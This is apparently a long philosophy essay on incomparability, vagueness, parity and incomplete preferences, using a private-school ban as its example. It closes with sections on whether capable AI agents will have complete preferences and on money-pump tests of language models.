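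1. Since "better" is vague, the range should have a blurred upper edge. At £8 billion, say, it is neither true nor false that exploitation is better.
2. It is false that preservation is better at £8 billion, because this is false everywhere in the range and above it.
3. By the collapsing principle, exploitation is better at £8 billion. So £8 billion was not a borderline case after all.

The same goes for any other sum near the edge. A hard range must therefore have sharp edges, so that one more pound could take exploitation from definitely not better to definitely better. Broome found this implausible and concluded that the range is soft. He admitted that his principle also gives soft ranges a sharp edge, between sums for which "exploitation is better" is true and sums for which it is not true, but he considered this less of a problem.

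To defend the principle, Broome imagined naming a suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Of the two candidates, Exe and Wye, Wye is definitely not the greater, while it is not false that Exe is. Obviously Exe should get the suburb, and Broome thought this could be obvious only if Exe was greater. But it could also be obvious because Exe might deserve the suburb and Wye definitely does not deserve it more, which makes Exe the safer choice even if it remains unsettled whether Exe is greater.

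Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, called the collapsing principle dubious. Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome that "better" is vague, offer a counterexample in which a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is borderline whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is definitely not lighter than the original bronze, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. So the statue must include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd.

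Constantinescu's work suggests a reply. He discusses a man who is taller than his friend only if we count the mole on his head, and argues that the vagueness is in what the man's name refers to, not in "taller than". We could say the same about the statue. But this reply does not help with a counterexample from Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. As Broome retells it, Elson prefers holidays in large countries to holidays in ones that are not large, and has no other preference about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France might be better than Ireland, so by the collapsing principle France is definitely better. That requires France to be definitely large, but the same reasoning about France and China requires it to be definitely not large.

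In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denied that Elson had derived a contradiction but argued that the principle was implausible anyway. In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) proposed a weaker version, on which *x* must be either better than *y* or equally good. This version avoids Elson's counterexample and still rules out hard ranges, but Broome sees no independent reason to accept it.

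### Broome's later defence

By 2022 Broome had changed his mind about the principle. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he accepts Elson's counterexample and calls Carlson's and Gustafsson's "effective". He still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he now relies mainly on the idea that comparisons change gradually. As the money from the rainforest rises, exploitation should come steadily closer to being better. It does so in a soft range, where it is better on more and more sharpenings, but it seems to make no progress in a hard range, where it is just as definitely not better at the top as at the bottom. Broome grants that a believer in hard ranges could explain the progress another way.

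His main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and trying to join the Free French in Britain. Broome adds a second day to the story. On the first day, the student can stay or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he can stay or take a more dangerous one. This time he leaves, so he ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

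If staying is definitely incommensurable with both routes, neither choice was wrong, because he didn't pick the worse of his two options on either day. If "better" is merely vague, he definitely chose the worse option on at least one day, though it may be indeterminate which. This is because, on every sharpening, either the safe route is better than staying, or staying is at least as good as the safe route and therefore better than the dangerous one.

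Broome thinks this is the right verdict. How much it counts depends on how sure we are that the student made a mistake, and Broome once held that the student might not have made one. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) also presents a formal model of value that allows both vagueness and incommensurability. So the vagueness view explains well why small improvements fail to settle hard choices, but Broome has not shown that it is the only possible explanation.

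### Does the word "better" require a ranking?

Dorr and colleagues base their argument for comparability on how people reason with comparative words of all kinds, including "funnier" and "healthier". If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. This would not follow if the two papers could be incomparable. Nobody reasons this way about relations that may hold in neither direction. If my carburettor is not part of your computer, it doesn't follow that your computer is part of my carburettor.

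A critic could answer that we assume two papers are comparable when we say one isn't as good as the other. Dorr and colleagues doubt this. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written but less accurate than Kyle's, and someone says it might be as good. It would be bizarre to reply, "Why do you assume that either is at least as good as the other?"

Their other main argument uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good, which they call Strong Monotonicity. This seemingly obvious principle conflicts with the small-improvement argument. Suppose we line up clarinet careers that differ only in salary, in steps of ten dollars. Some are good and some are not, so at some point a good career comes just above one that isn't good, say at $40,000 and $39,990. If small improvements never settle hard comparisons, there should be a legal career that is incomparable with both.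 But if that legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career paying $39,990, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the one paying $40,000, so it can't be incomparable with both.

- If it is good, it is better than the clarinet career that pays $39,990.
- If it is not good, the clarinet career that pays $40,000 is better than it.

Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of the two. A believer in incomparability could say that small improvements make the careers comparable only at this one point in the line. But we can repeat the argument with "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", and each gives another such point. It would be odd for ten dollars to matter so much at just these salaries. Dorr and colleagues conclude that it is better to accept comparability and treat the apparent exceptions as borderline cases. They accept that ten dollars, or even a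 cent, can separate a good career from one that isn't, and think this is no stranger than other consequences of vagueness.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that objects can be incomparable in value. Anyone who believes in incomparability but does not want to posit special salaries has to reject Strong Monotonicity. Gustafsson has rejected it for "good" because, combined with his other assumptions about value, it rules out incomparability.

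Exam marks show how Strong Monotonicity might fail. Suppose a good student is one who gets at least 50 in both music and law. Ann gets 50 in each, while Bob gets 49 in music and 95 in law. Ann is therefore a good student and Bob is not, but it is hardly obvious that Ann is better. Dorr and colleagues could answer that the standard is a pass mark, and that in ordinary English we would hesitate to call Ann good while denying that Bob is. That seems right about the word "good". But governments sometimes judge policies by minimum standards on several values, and someone who thinks that meeting those standards is what makes a policy good has a reason to doubt the principle.

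An argument from language also has limits. Dorr and colleagues allow that philosophers may define a technical relation that leaves some pairs unranked, and that this relation may be important. For example, we could call one policy superior to another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Most pairs of policies would then be unranked, including the ban and the present law. Dorr and colleagues would say that we had changed the subject, because the original question was which policy is better.

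### What is left to calculate

With the hypothetical figures for the ban, the result depends on whether the weight on liberty is above or below 1.5. Voters may hesitate in the same way whichever explanation is right, but a programmer's task would depend on which one is.

If we are merely ignorant, there is a correct weight to discover. A program that used it would rank the two policies correctly, and one that used any other weight on the same side of 1.5 would also rank them correctly, but only by luck. Until someone finds the correct weight, a program can only estimate the probability that this weight is below 1.5.

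If "better" is vague, no research will find the weight. A program can work out which verdicts hold on every acceptable way of making "better" precise. One such verdict is that the ban with pianos is better than the ban without them. To settle the other comparisons, someone has to stipulate a weight, much as legislators choose an exact age of adulthood. Any weight from 1 to 2 would be acceptable, though where that range begins and ends may also be vague.

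The comparability thesis does not supply a weight either. If it is true, a program that answers "better, worse or equally good" for every pair of options is always right, but that answer does not help a government choose between them. The thesis does rule out a real gap in the ranking, which leaves ignorance or vagueness to explain why some options seem impossible to rank.

If Carlson and Risberg are right that there can be gaps, and the school case is one, then a program that applies any single weight will give a false result for it. Stipulating a weight might help the government decide, but it would not make the result true. The accurate output would be a partial ranking that leaves this pair unordered, however much information about schools the program had.

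## Can options be comparable without one being better or the two being equal?

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argued that parity is a fourth way for options to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. On her account, if a ban on private schools is neither better nor worse than the present law, and the two are not equally good, they could still be comparable, because they might be on a par.

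Chang thinks parity is a way of being comparable, not another name for incomparability. She asks us to imagine a philosopher who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good options incomparable. He has overlooked equality, and she thinks most philosophers have similarly overlooked parity.

Confusingly, the comparability thesis rules out parity, because it requires one of any two options to be at least as good as the other. Anyone who accepts Dorr and colleagues' arguments for the thesis should therefore reject both parity and incomparability.

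### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang argues by elimination, starting from the small-improvement argument. If sound, it shows that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain every such case. Someone who tastes a coffee and a jasmine tea knows all she needs to judge which tastes better to her, and she may still find neither better, even after a slight improvement to the tea.

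The chaining argument is then meant to show that some of these options are still comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative.

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, the very bad artist, because Mozart is obviously more creative.
2. A series of imaginary sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Each differs from the one before by a slight improvement in a single respect.
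3. A small difference in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. So if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. Mozart is therefore comparable with Michelangelo. Since none of the three standard relations holds between them, a fourth must.

Chang calls the third step the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. We could apply it to schools by imagining a series of versions of the ban, each leaving state schools with slightly less money than the one before, until most children have no teachers. The final version is clearly worse than the present law, and so comparable with it. If the principle holds here, the original ban is comparable with the present law too.

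But the principle has exceptions. Suppose we think one person's welfare cannot be balanced against another's, so we call an outcome better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In the first outcome, Ann has 10 and Bob has 9. In the second, Ann has 9 and Bob has 10. These outcomes are incomparable, but if we raise Ann's 9 to 10, the second becomes better. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where the relevant considerations can be traded off against each other.

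This is a serious limit for political choices. Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks some goods have a status rather than a weight, could say the principle doesn't apply to them. Chang replies that we have to look at each case, and that hard cases don't usually involve a rule that makes the options incomparable.

A small change can also bring in a new value. For example, a lawyer whose salary keeps rising may eventually join the upper class, and that might matter to the comparison in its own right. Chang answers that she needs only one series without such a jump, and that the series of sculptors seems to be one.

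### The sorites objection

The principle resembles a step in the sorites paradox. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so it seems to follow that someone with a million pounds is not rich. The paradox arises because "rich" is vague. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument probably goes wrong in the same way.

Chang anticipated this problem and pointed out that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, however often we do it. "Comparable" may be as precise as "natural number", since things don't seem to be more or less comparable. But her main defence was that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

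Elson replies that the vagueness could be elsewhere in the series. Perhaps Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, and some sculptors between Michelangelo and Talentlessi are borderline. Chang could then be right about Michelangelo, and her argument would still be a sorites. If there is instead a sharp boundary, one tiny improvement does turn comparability into incomparability, so anyone who believes in such a boundary already rejects Chang's principle. Either way, the argument gives a believer in incomparability no new reason to change their mind.

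Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. We know that something has gone wrong in the puzzle about money because we know that a millionaire is rich, but we don't independently know that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

### Rough equality and parity

James Griffin and Derek Parfit had already proposed a similar relation in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Parfit's in which two poets and a novelist compete for a prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but not better than the Novelist. Parfit called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal". He didn't mean that the difference between them was small, or that the choice mattered little. He later spoke of "imprecise" equality, which he distinguished from vagueness.

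Parity grew out of conversations with Parfit. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, her Oxford thesis, recalls that she raised her hand in his class to suggest a solution to a problem, and found that he had a similar idea. But she thinks Parfit kept the three standard relations and allowed each to be precise or rough. Parity is not a rough kind of equality. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains it by asking whether a difference in value favours one option and whether its size is zero:

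| Relation | Favours one option? | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | More than zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | More than zero |

Chang thinks options are on a par if they have very different qualities but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, may be delicious in very different ways.

A difference that has a size but favours neither side is hard to picture. Two towns at the same latitude can be a hundred miles apart, but that distance isn't a difference in how far north they are. A critic could say that sorbet and pie likewise taste different but are equally tasty. Chang would answer with the small-improvement argument. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie with a dollop of cream would make it tastier than the sorbet, but it may not.

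Parity also means that a policy can be no worse than another on any value, and better on one, without being better overall. Suppose the ban and the present law are on a par for liberty and for equality, and the ban is slightly better for welfare. The two could still be on a par overall. This doesn't contradict the usual Pareto test, which requires a policy to be at least as good on every value, because when two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other.

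### When people may prefer either

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity without mentioning sizes. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, analyses comparisons by asking what people ought to prefer and what they may prefer:

- One option is better if we ought to prefer it.
- Two options are equally good if we ought to be indifferent between them.
- They are on a par if we may prefer either.
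- They are incomparable if we ought to have no preference and not be indifferent either.

He was simplifying a proposal by Joshua Gert, who gave each option an interval of permissible strengths of preference. In Gert's model, one option is better than another if its whole interval lies higher. Rabinowicz objects that this fails when both options can improve slightly. Suppose pianos would improve the ban and free music lessons would improve the present law, but neither addition would make its policy better than the other policy. The intervals would then have to satisfy:

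top of ban < bottom of ban with pianos ≤ top of present law < bottom of present law with lessons ≤ top of ban

So the top of the ban's interval would be lower than itself. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang (2005) also gives a proof that intervals cannot represent parity.

Rabinowicz instead uses a set of permissible rankings. One option is better than another if it is higher in every ranking in the set. Two options are on a par if some rankings put one higher and some put the other higher. With the hypothetical figures used earlier, the ban scores 6 − 4*w* and the present law scores 0, where *w* is the weight on liberty. If people may adopt any weight from 1 to 2, the policies are on a par, because someone who chooses 1.2 may prefer the ban and someone who chooses 1.8 may prefer the present law. But everyone ought to prefer the ban with pianos to the ban without them. Representing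 this pattern requires a set of scores rather than a single score.

The model doesn't determine which weights are permissible. Someone who thinks 1.2 is the only correct weight will accept Rabinowicz's definitions but deny that these policies are on a par.

### Almost better

Permissible rankings can disagree a lot or a little. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, find it hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Comparing Einstein with Chopin seems a little easier, comparing him with Schumann seems easier still, and he was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They propose using the share of permissible rankings that put one option above another to measure how close it is to being better. If the share is nearly 100%, the option is "almost better".

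If we spread the weights on liberty evenly from 1 to 2, the ban ranks above the present law under 50% of them. With pianos, the share is 52.5%. If the ban raised welfare by 2.6 instead of 1, the share would be 90%.

These percentages depend on how we count the weightings. We could instead fix the weight on liberty at 1 and spread a shared weight on equality and welfare evenly from 0.5 to 1. This allows the same rankings, but the ban without pianos now ranks higher on 67% of them. Hájek and Rabinowicz let some rankings count for more than others, choosing how much each counts to fit our judgements about the options. So we can use a percentage to make those judgements more exact, but not to determine who is right when people judge differently.

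"Almost better" also behaves differently from "better". Suppose there are three permissible rankings of four policies:

| | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | C | B | A |
| | B | A | D |
| | A | D | C |
| Worst | D | C | B |

Two of the three rankings put B above A, two put C above B, and two put D above C, but all three put A above D. Two out of three is not nearly all, but with 101 policies and 100 rankings, the same pattern puts each policy above the previous one in 99 of the rankings. A government could therefore pass a hundred reforms, each almost better than the law it replaced, and end up with a law that was definitely worse than the original.

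Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the idea to answer an argument about population. Starting with people who have excellent lives, we repeatedly make the population much larger and everyone's life slightly worse. If each change is an improvement, a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than the one we started with. They suggest that some of the changes are only almost improvements. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls their proposal a step forward, but objects that avoiding the conclusion this way has major drawbacks, partly because weaker assumptions also lead to it.

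### Is parity just vagueness?

The permissible weights, from 1 to 2, are the same numbers used earlier to make "better" precise. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that someone who thinks "better" is vague could use their whole model. The two views still disagree about whether one of the three standard relations holds between the ban and the present law.

Chang separates the two by the difference she sees between hard comparisons and borderline baldness. We could toss a coin to decide whether to call a borderline man bald, but tossing one to choose between two weightings wouldn't settle whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, because people could still argue about which weighting to use.

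People can find plenty to argue about in vague cases too, as Dorr and colleagues said of borderline good careers. The test is also awkward for Rabinowicz, because if two people may each adopt their own weighting, it is unclear what is left for them to argue about.

Hájek and Rabinowicz show that a comparative word could leave some pairs unranked without being vague. They imagine a society in which people's standing depends only on their family tree. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. If two people come from unrelated families, neither stands higher and they aren't equal, but nothing about this is vague. It doesn't follow that "better" works the same way.

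### Committing to an option

Chang thinks what we should do depends on which relation holds. If two careers are equally good, we can toss a coin. If they are incomparable, we have no rational basis for choosing. If they are on a par, we can create a reason to choose one by committing to it.

Chang calls reasons that come from outside us "given" and reasons that we create by committing "will-based". Suppose a career in law offers a student financial security, a career in philosophy offers her intellectual excitement, and the two are on a par. If she commits to financial security, she gains a new reason to become a lawyer, and may now have most reason to do so. Another student could commit to philosophy just as rationally. Chang thinks people have this power only when their given reasons are on a par, so nobody can use it to create a good reason for murder.

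One problem is that the student already counted financial security when she compared the careers. Chang accuses Joseph Raz of this kind of double counting for saying that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose it over an incomparable banana. Chang would answer that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, one of them the student's own will. But Chang also says that people can undo a commitment in the next moment. A reason the student can cancel whenever she likes doesn't seem to give her much guidance.

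Chang rejects tossing a coin between options on a par, but she allows people to drift, for example by going to law school because it is the path of least resistance. It is not clear why drifting is rational if tossing a coin is not, since neither goes against the person's given reasons. Chang wants AI systems to hand such choices back to people, and in an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she says that drifting "would be a shame". That also seems a better objection to tossing a coin than calling it irrational. Someone who relies on a coin may not choose badly, but she gives up a chance to shape her own life.

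### Can a divided public commit?

Chang describes commitments as "solo activities of the will" that need no recognition from anyone else, and contrasts them with promises, which do need it. A law also depends on recognition, by courts and citizens. So if the school ban and the present law are on a par, a vote in Parliament for one of them is in this respect more like a promise than a commitment.

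The people who voted against a ban have not committed to it. Other people's commitment to equality doesn't give a Charedi mother a will-based reason to support the ban. She may have a reason to obey it out of respect for democracy, but in Chang's terms that is a given reason.

Commitment could even make the public more divided. Suppose Ann commits to equality of opportunity and Bob commits to parents' liberty. Before they committed, neither had most reason to support one policy over the other. Now each does, and they support different policies.

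A country can still have good reasons to stick with its choice. Once private schools have sold their buildings and their pupils have moved, lifting the ban would be expensive and disruptive. That gives even people who never committed to the ban some reason to keep it.

Hájek and Rabinowicz compare permissible rankings to the opinions of jurors, but a ranking doesn't become permissible because members of the public hold it. The bigoted majority in Bernard Williams's example holds an impermissible one, which ranks removing a minority above leaving them in peace. There may also be a reasonable weighting of liberty, equality and welfare that no voter has ever adopted.

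## Is it irrational to choose without a complete ranking?

A government that cannot rank a school ban against the present law still has to choose, because doing nothing keeps the present law. Sen distinguished two rules it could follow:

- **Optimizing:** choose an option that is at least as good as every other.
- **Maximizing:** choose any option that no other option is better than.

If the ranking is complete, optimizing and maximizing allow the same choices. If the ban and the present law are unranked, neither is at least as good as the other, so optimizing allows neither. Maximizing allows both, because neither is worse than the other. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. An optimizing mule would have no permissible choice, while a maximizing mule could walk to either. Maximizing in Sen's sense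 doesn't require giving the options numerical values.

Maximizing still rules out some options. A government that could have the ban with pianos cannot choose the ban without them. Problems begin when the government has to make several choices in a row.

### Losing through permissible choices

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant one to the full one. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a job he prefers. After three swaps he is back in his original job and $60 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

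Unranked options can lead to a similar loss even if nobody's preferences are circular. Suppose a government has policy A, a tax on school fees plus free music lessons in state schools. It can switch to B, a ban on private schools, and then from B to A−, the tax without the lessons. It prefers A to A− but ranks neither against B.

1. It may switch from A to B, because A is not better than B.
2. It may then switch from B to A−, because B is not better than A−.

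The government has now lost the music lessons, which it could have kept without giving up anything else, even though it knew from the start which choices it would face. Sartre's student does the same in Broome's version of the story, when he turns down the safe route to Britain and then takes the dangerous one.

The government doesn't have to make the second switch, so this pump might not work. Gustafsson accepts this but argues that even the first switch is irrational. It is irrational to end up with A− when you could have kept A, so if the government makes both switches, at least one must be a mistake. It can't be the second, because A is no longer available by then and the government has no preference between B and A−, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the government does later, so the first switch is a mistake even if the government then keeps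 the ban.

The government should therefore take a precaution. It should not give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with something worse and offers nothing better. Gustafsson uses this rule to build a pump that does force a loss. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, and B− slightly worse than B, with every version of A unranked against every version of B. The government makes up to four choices, and plans them by working backwards from the last:

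| Step | Choice | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A or B− | Either, since they are unranked |
| 3 | B or go on to step 4 | Take B, since step 4 could bring B− and offers nothing better than B |
| 2 | A−− or go on to step 3 | Either, since step 3 leads to B, which is unranked against A−− |
| 1 | A− or go on to step 2 | Take A−, since step 2 could bring A−− and leads to nothing better than A− |

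So the government takes A− at once, although it could have had A by going on three times and then choosing A. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He thinks this holds even if nobody is likely to face this pump, because whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. He doesn't require people to rank every pair of options in advance. They only need some way to reach a ranking when they compare two options, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored the answer.

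### Remembering what one gave up

The precaution is hard to accept because it applies even to a government that seems to have nothing to guard against. Gustafsson's argument does not depend on what the government expects to do later, so it rules out the first switch even if the government is certain that it would keep the ban.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a different safeguard, which is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. A government that gave up A for B would then refuse A−. In the four-step pump, it would refuse A−− after turning down A−, and B− after turning down B, so it would end up with A or B and lose nothing.

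Thornley shows that an agent can follow this rule without acting against its preferences, if they are transitive and it can see what choices lie ahead. Suppose a government refused W earlier and must now choose between X, which is worse than W, and Y, which is worse than X. The rule forbids X, but choosing Y would go against the government's preferences. Since those preferences are transitive, Y is also worse than W. A government that looked ahead would have seen that refusing W would leave it with only worse options, so it would have taken W.

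Gustafsson objects that the past should not matter. Once A is gone, it is a sunk cost, and he sees nothing irrational in choosing A− over B. He may be right, but the rule's defenders don't need to claim that breaking it is irrational. If the government may choose either option, it may also use its own history to decide between them, just as it may toss a coin. Using its history also protects it from the loss, which a coin toss does not.

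Governments may find this harder than individuals do. Broome once argued that a decision binds a person only until she repudiates it, which would allow Sartre's student to change his mind without making a mistake. A British Parliament cannot bind its successors, so a newly elected one could repudiate the switch to a ban and bring back the tax but not the music lessons. Both Parliaments could have acted rationally, yet pupils would have lost their lessons for nothing.

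Petersen offers a more general rule, which builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule excludes any option that is worse than another, and then any option exactly as good as an excluded one. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds that an agent must not continue with a plan that was worse than another it could have followed earlier. He proves that an agent who follows the resulting rule and knows what choices lie ahead never ends up with less than it could have had, and he extends the result to uncertain outcomes.

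A government that honours its earlier choices may seem to have a complete ranking. After it gives up A for B and refuses A−, an observer might think it prefers B to A−. Petersen replies that once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat hay, but it could just as well have set off for the water. When unforeseen options appear, an agent's earlier choices can close some of the gaps in its ranking, but Petersen proves a limit to this. If the options fall into three groups and the agent can compare them only within a group, its choice among at least three of them will always stay arbitrary.

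A commenter replied that the rule simply fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. This is a fair worry for anyone predicting what an AI will do once it has started. But it does not show that the agent needed a complete ranking to avoid the loss, since it could have picked its plan at random.

### Two sealed envelopes

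Incomplete preferences raise a different problem when outcomes are uncertain. Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises it for people whose lack of preference survives a small improvement. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate his puzzle with careers. Suppose Ann has no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, and an extra dollar of salary would not change this. She must choose one of two sealed envelopes. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which job goes in which, and has then added a dollar to the salary in the right-hand one:

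| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | Lawyer | Poet |
| Right envelope | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Should Ann prefer the right envelope? Two plausible principles give different answers.

- **Stochastic dominance:** Prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of better outcomes. Each envelope gives Ann a 50% chance of each career, and the right one adds a dollar, so she should prefer it.
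- **Statewise maximality:** You need not prefer a gamble if, whatever happens, you would not prefer its outcome. If the coin landed heads, Ann does not prefer being a poet with an extra dollar to being a lawyer. If it landed tails, she does not prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar to being a poet. So she need not prefer the right envelope.

The two principles do not conflict for someone whose preferences are complete and transitive. If she never prefers the contents of the right envelope, then the contents of the left are always at least as good, and the right envelope can't give her better chances.

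The main argument for statewise maximality is that Ann already knows she would have no preference if she saw the coin, whichever way it landed, so it seems odd to insist that she have one now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that people can't always have the preferences they would have if they knew more. Suppose one gamble pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. If Ann saw the coin, she would certainly prefer one of them, but until she sees it she should be indifferent.

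They also think Ann should look at why she likes each career. Poetry is more fulfilling, but both envelopes give her the same chance of being a poet. The right envelope is better for money. So nothing she cares about favours the left one.

Another of their examples shows that someone can reasonably prefer a sure offer to a gamble without preferring it to any of the gamble's possible outcomes. One job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday. The alternative is a mystery package, with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the first offer against either possible package. But the mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so she has good reason to prefer the first offer if each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and so is each extra day.

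*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also sides with stochastic dominance, and this seems correct. If someone faced a thousand such pairs of envelopes, with smaller prizes than careers, always taking the right-hand envelope would give her about the same mix of prizes as always taking the left-hand one, plus $1,000.

But rejecting statewise maximality may not remove every difficulty. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody argues that no decision theory for people like Ann can satisfy a few constraints that each seem plausible. This is a drawback of allowing incomplete preferences, but it doesn't prove them irrational. A complete ranking would avoid the conflict, but Ann would have to invent an exchange rate between money and fulfilment that she doesn't believe in.

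### Will capable AI agents have complete preferences?

Some writers on AI safety argue that capable AI agents will end up maximizing expected utility. An agent does this if we can give every outcome a number such that the agent always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Such an agent has complete preferences. These writers claim that "coherence theorems" show that any other agent is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way it cares about and better in none. They expect a capable AI to avoid such strategies.

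Thornley replies that no theorem says this. The ones that people cite say other things:

| Theorem or argument | What it assumes about preferences | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Completeness, transitivity and two further axioms about gambles | The agent maximizes expected utility |
| Savage | A similar set of axioms | The same, with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences |
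| Dutch book arguments | Nothing | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money for certain |
| Cox | Nothing | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Completeness and transitivity | Only agents that maximize expected utility avoid dominated policies |

The first two do not mention losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete, so it can't be a reason to think that an AI's preferences will become complete.

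A commenter on Thornley's post offered a theorem: if an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no series of switches that ends where it began can make the agent pay, then its preferences are not circular. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left out an assumption.

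Money-pump arguments might fill the gap, but they also rest on assumptions. Gustafsson's argument against incomplete preferences works only if the agent ignores what it has already turned down. His arguments for full transitivity, and for axioms as strong as expected utility theory requires, assume completeness. His argument against circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, so a capable AI still has a good reason to avoid them.

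Gustafsson asks whether incomplete preferences are rational, so a loss in one far-fetched case is enough for his argument. Thornley asks what AI agents will be like, which depends on whether they will often face such cases and whether they will fail to protect themselves. An AI could follow Thornley's rule by keeping a record of the options it has refused, but several copies that did not share their records might still jointly make the government's two switches. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, likewise concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails.

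Research on current language models does not settle whether it is irrational to choose without a complete ranking. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Tak and colleagues tested models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but far fewer when models reasoned more before answering. Chadwick and colleagues found that language models' circular preferences and inconsistent probabilities made it possible to pump money from them. These results suggest that better reasoning makes models more consistent, but not that it fills every gap in their preferences. A model forced to choose between two options will pick one even if it cannot rank them, so detecting a gap takes a test like Chang's ten-dollar raise.

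Developers might still give AI agents complete preferences because such agents are simpler to build. Even then, the agents could care about very different things. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a forum post from May 2026, describes a trading program that copies a profit-maximizing trader whenever the trader would act legally, and otherwise makes no trades. We can describe both this program and one that ignores the law as maximizing a utility function. Similarly, two AIs could have complete rankings, one putting the school ban above the present law and the other putting it below, and no money pump would work on either.

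## Can the weights be inferred from what people and governments choose?

A government's choices may seem to reveal a weighting even if the government has none in mind. Any law that gives up some liberty for some equality or welfare trades them at some rate, which economists call an implied price. On this argument, the rates already exist, and anyone who studied enough laws could work them out and apply them to the next one. Developers make a similar inference when they train AI models on people's choices between answers.

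Exempting the cheapest private schools from VAT would have cost about £30 million a year. The government refused, so it seems to have valued whatever the exemption would have protected at less than that.

The argument is a good reply to officials who say they never put a price on such things. A transport department with a fixed budget has to decide which dangerous junctions to rebuild, and when it leaves one alone, it accepts some risk of death to save money. But these decisions don't show that the department trades risk for money at a single rate.

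### What one choice reveals

With the hypothetical figures used earlier, a ban on private schools scores 6 − 4*w* and the present law scores 0, where *w* is the weight on liberty. If Parliament rejects the ban because it scores lower, *w* must be more than 1.5, but it could be 1.6 or 1,000.

More choices can narrow the range. Suppose the VAT charge lowered liberty by 1 and raised equality and welfare by a combined 1.8. If Parliament passed it because of these effects, *w* must be less than 1.8, so the two decisions together imply that *w* is between 1.5 and 1.8. But if a later Parliament passes the ban, no value of *w* fits all three decisions. These calculations also assume that equality and welfare each have a weight of 1. If all three weights are unknown, each choice only rules out some combinations of them.

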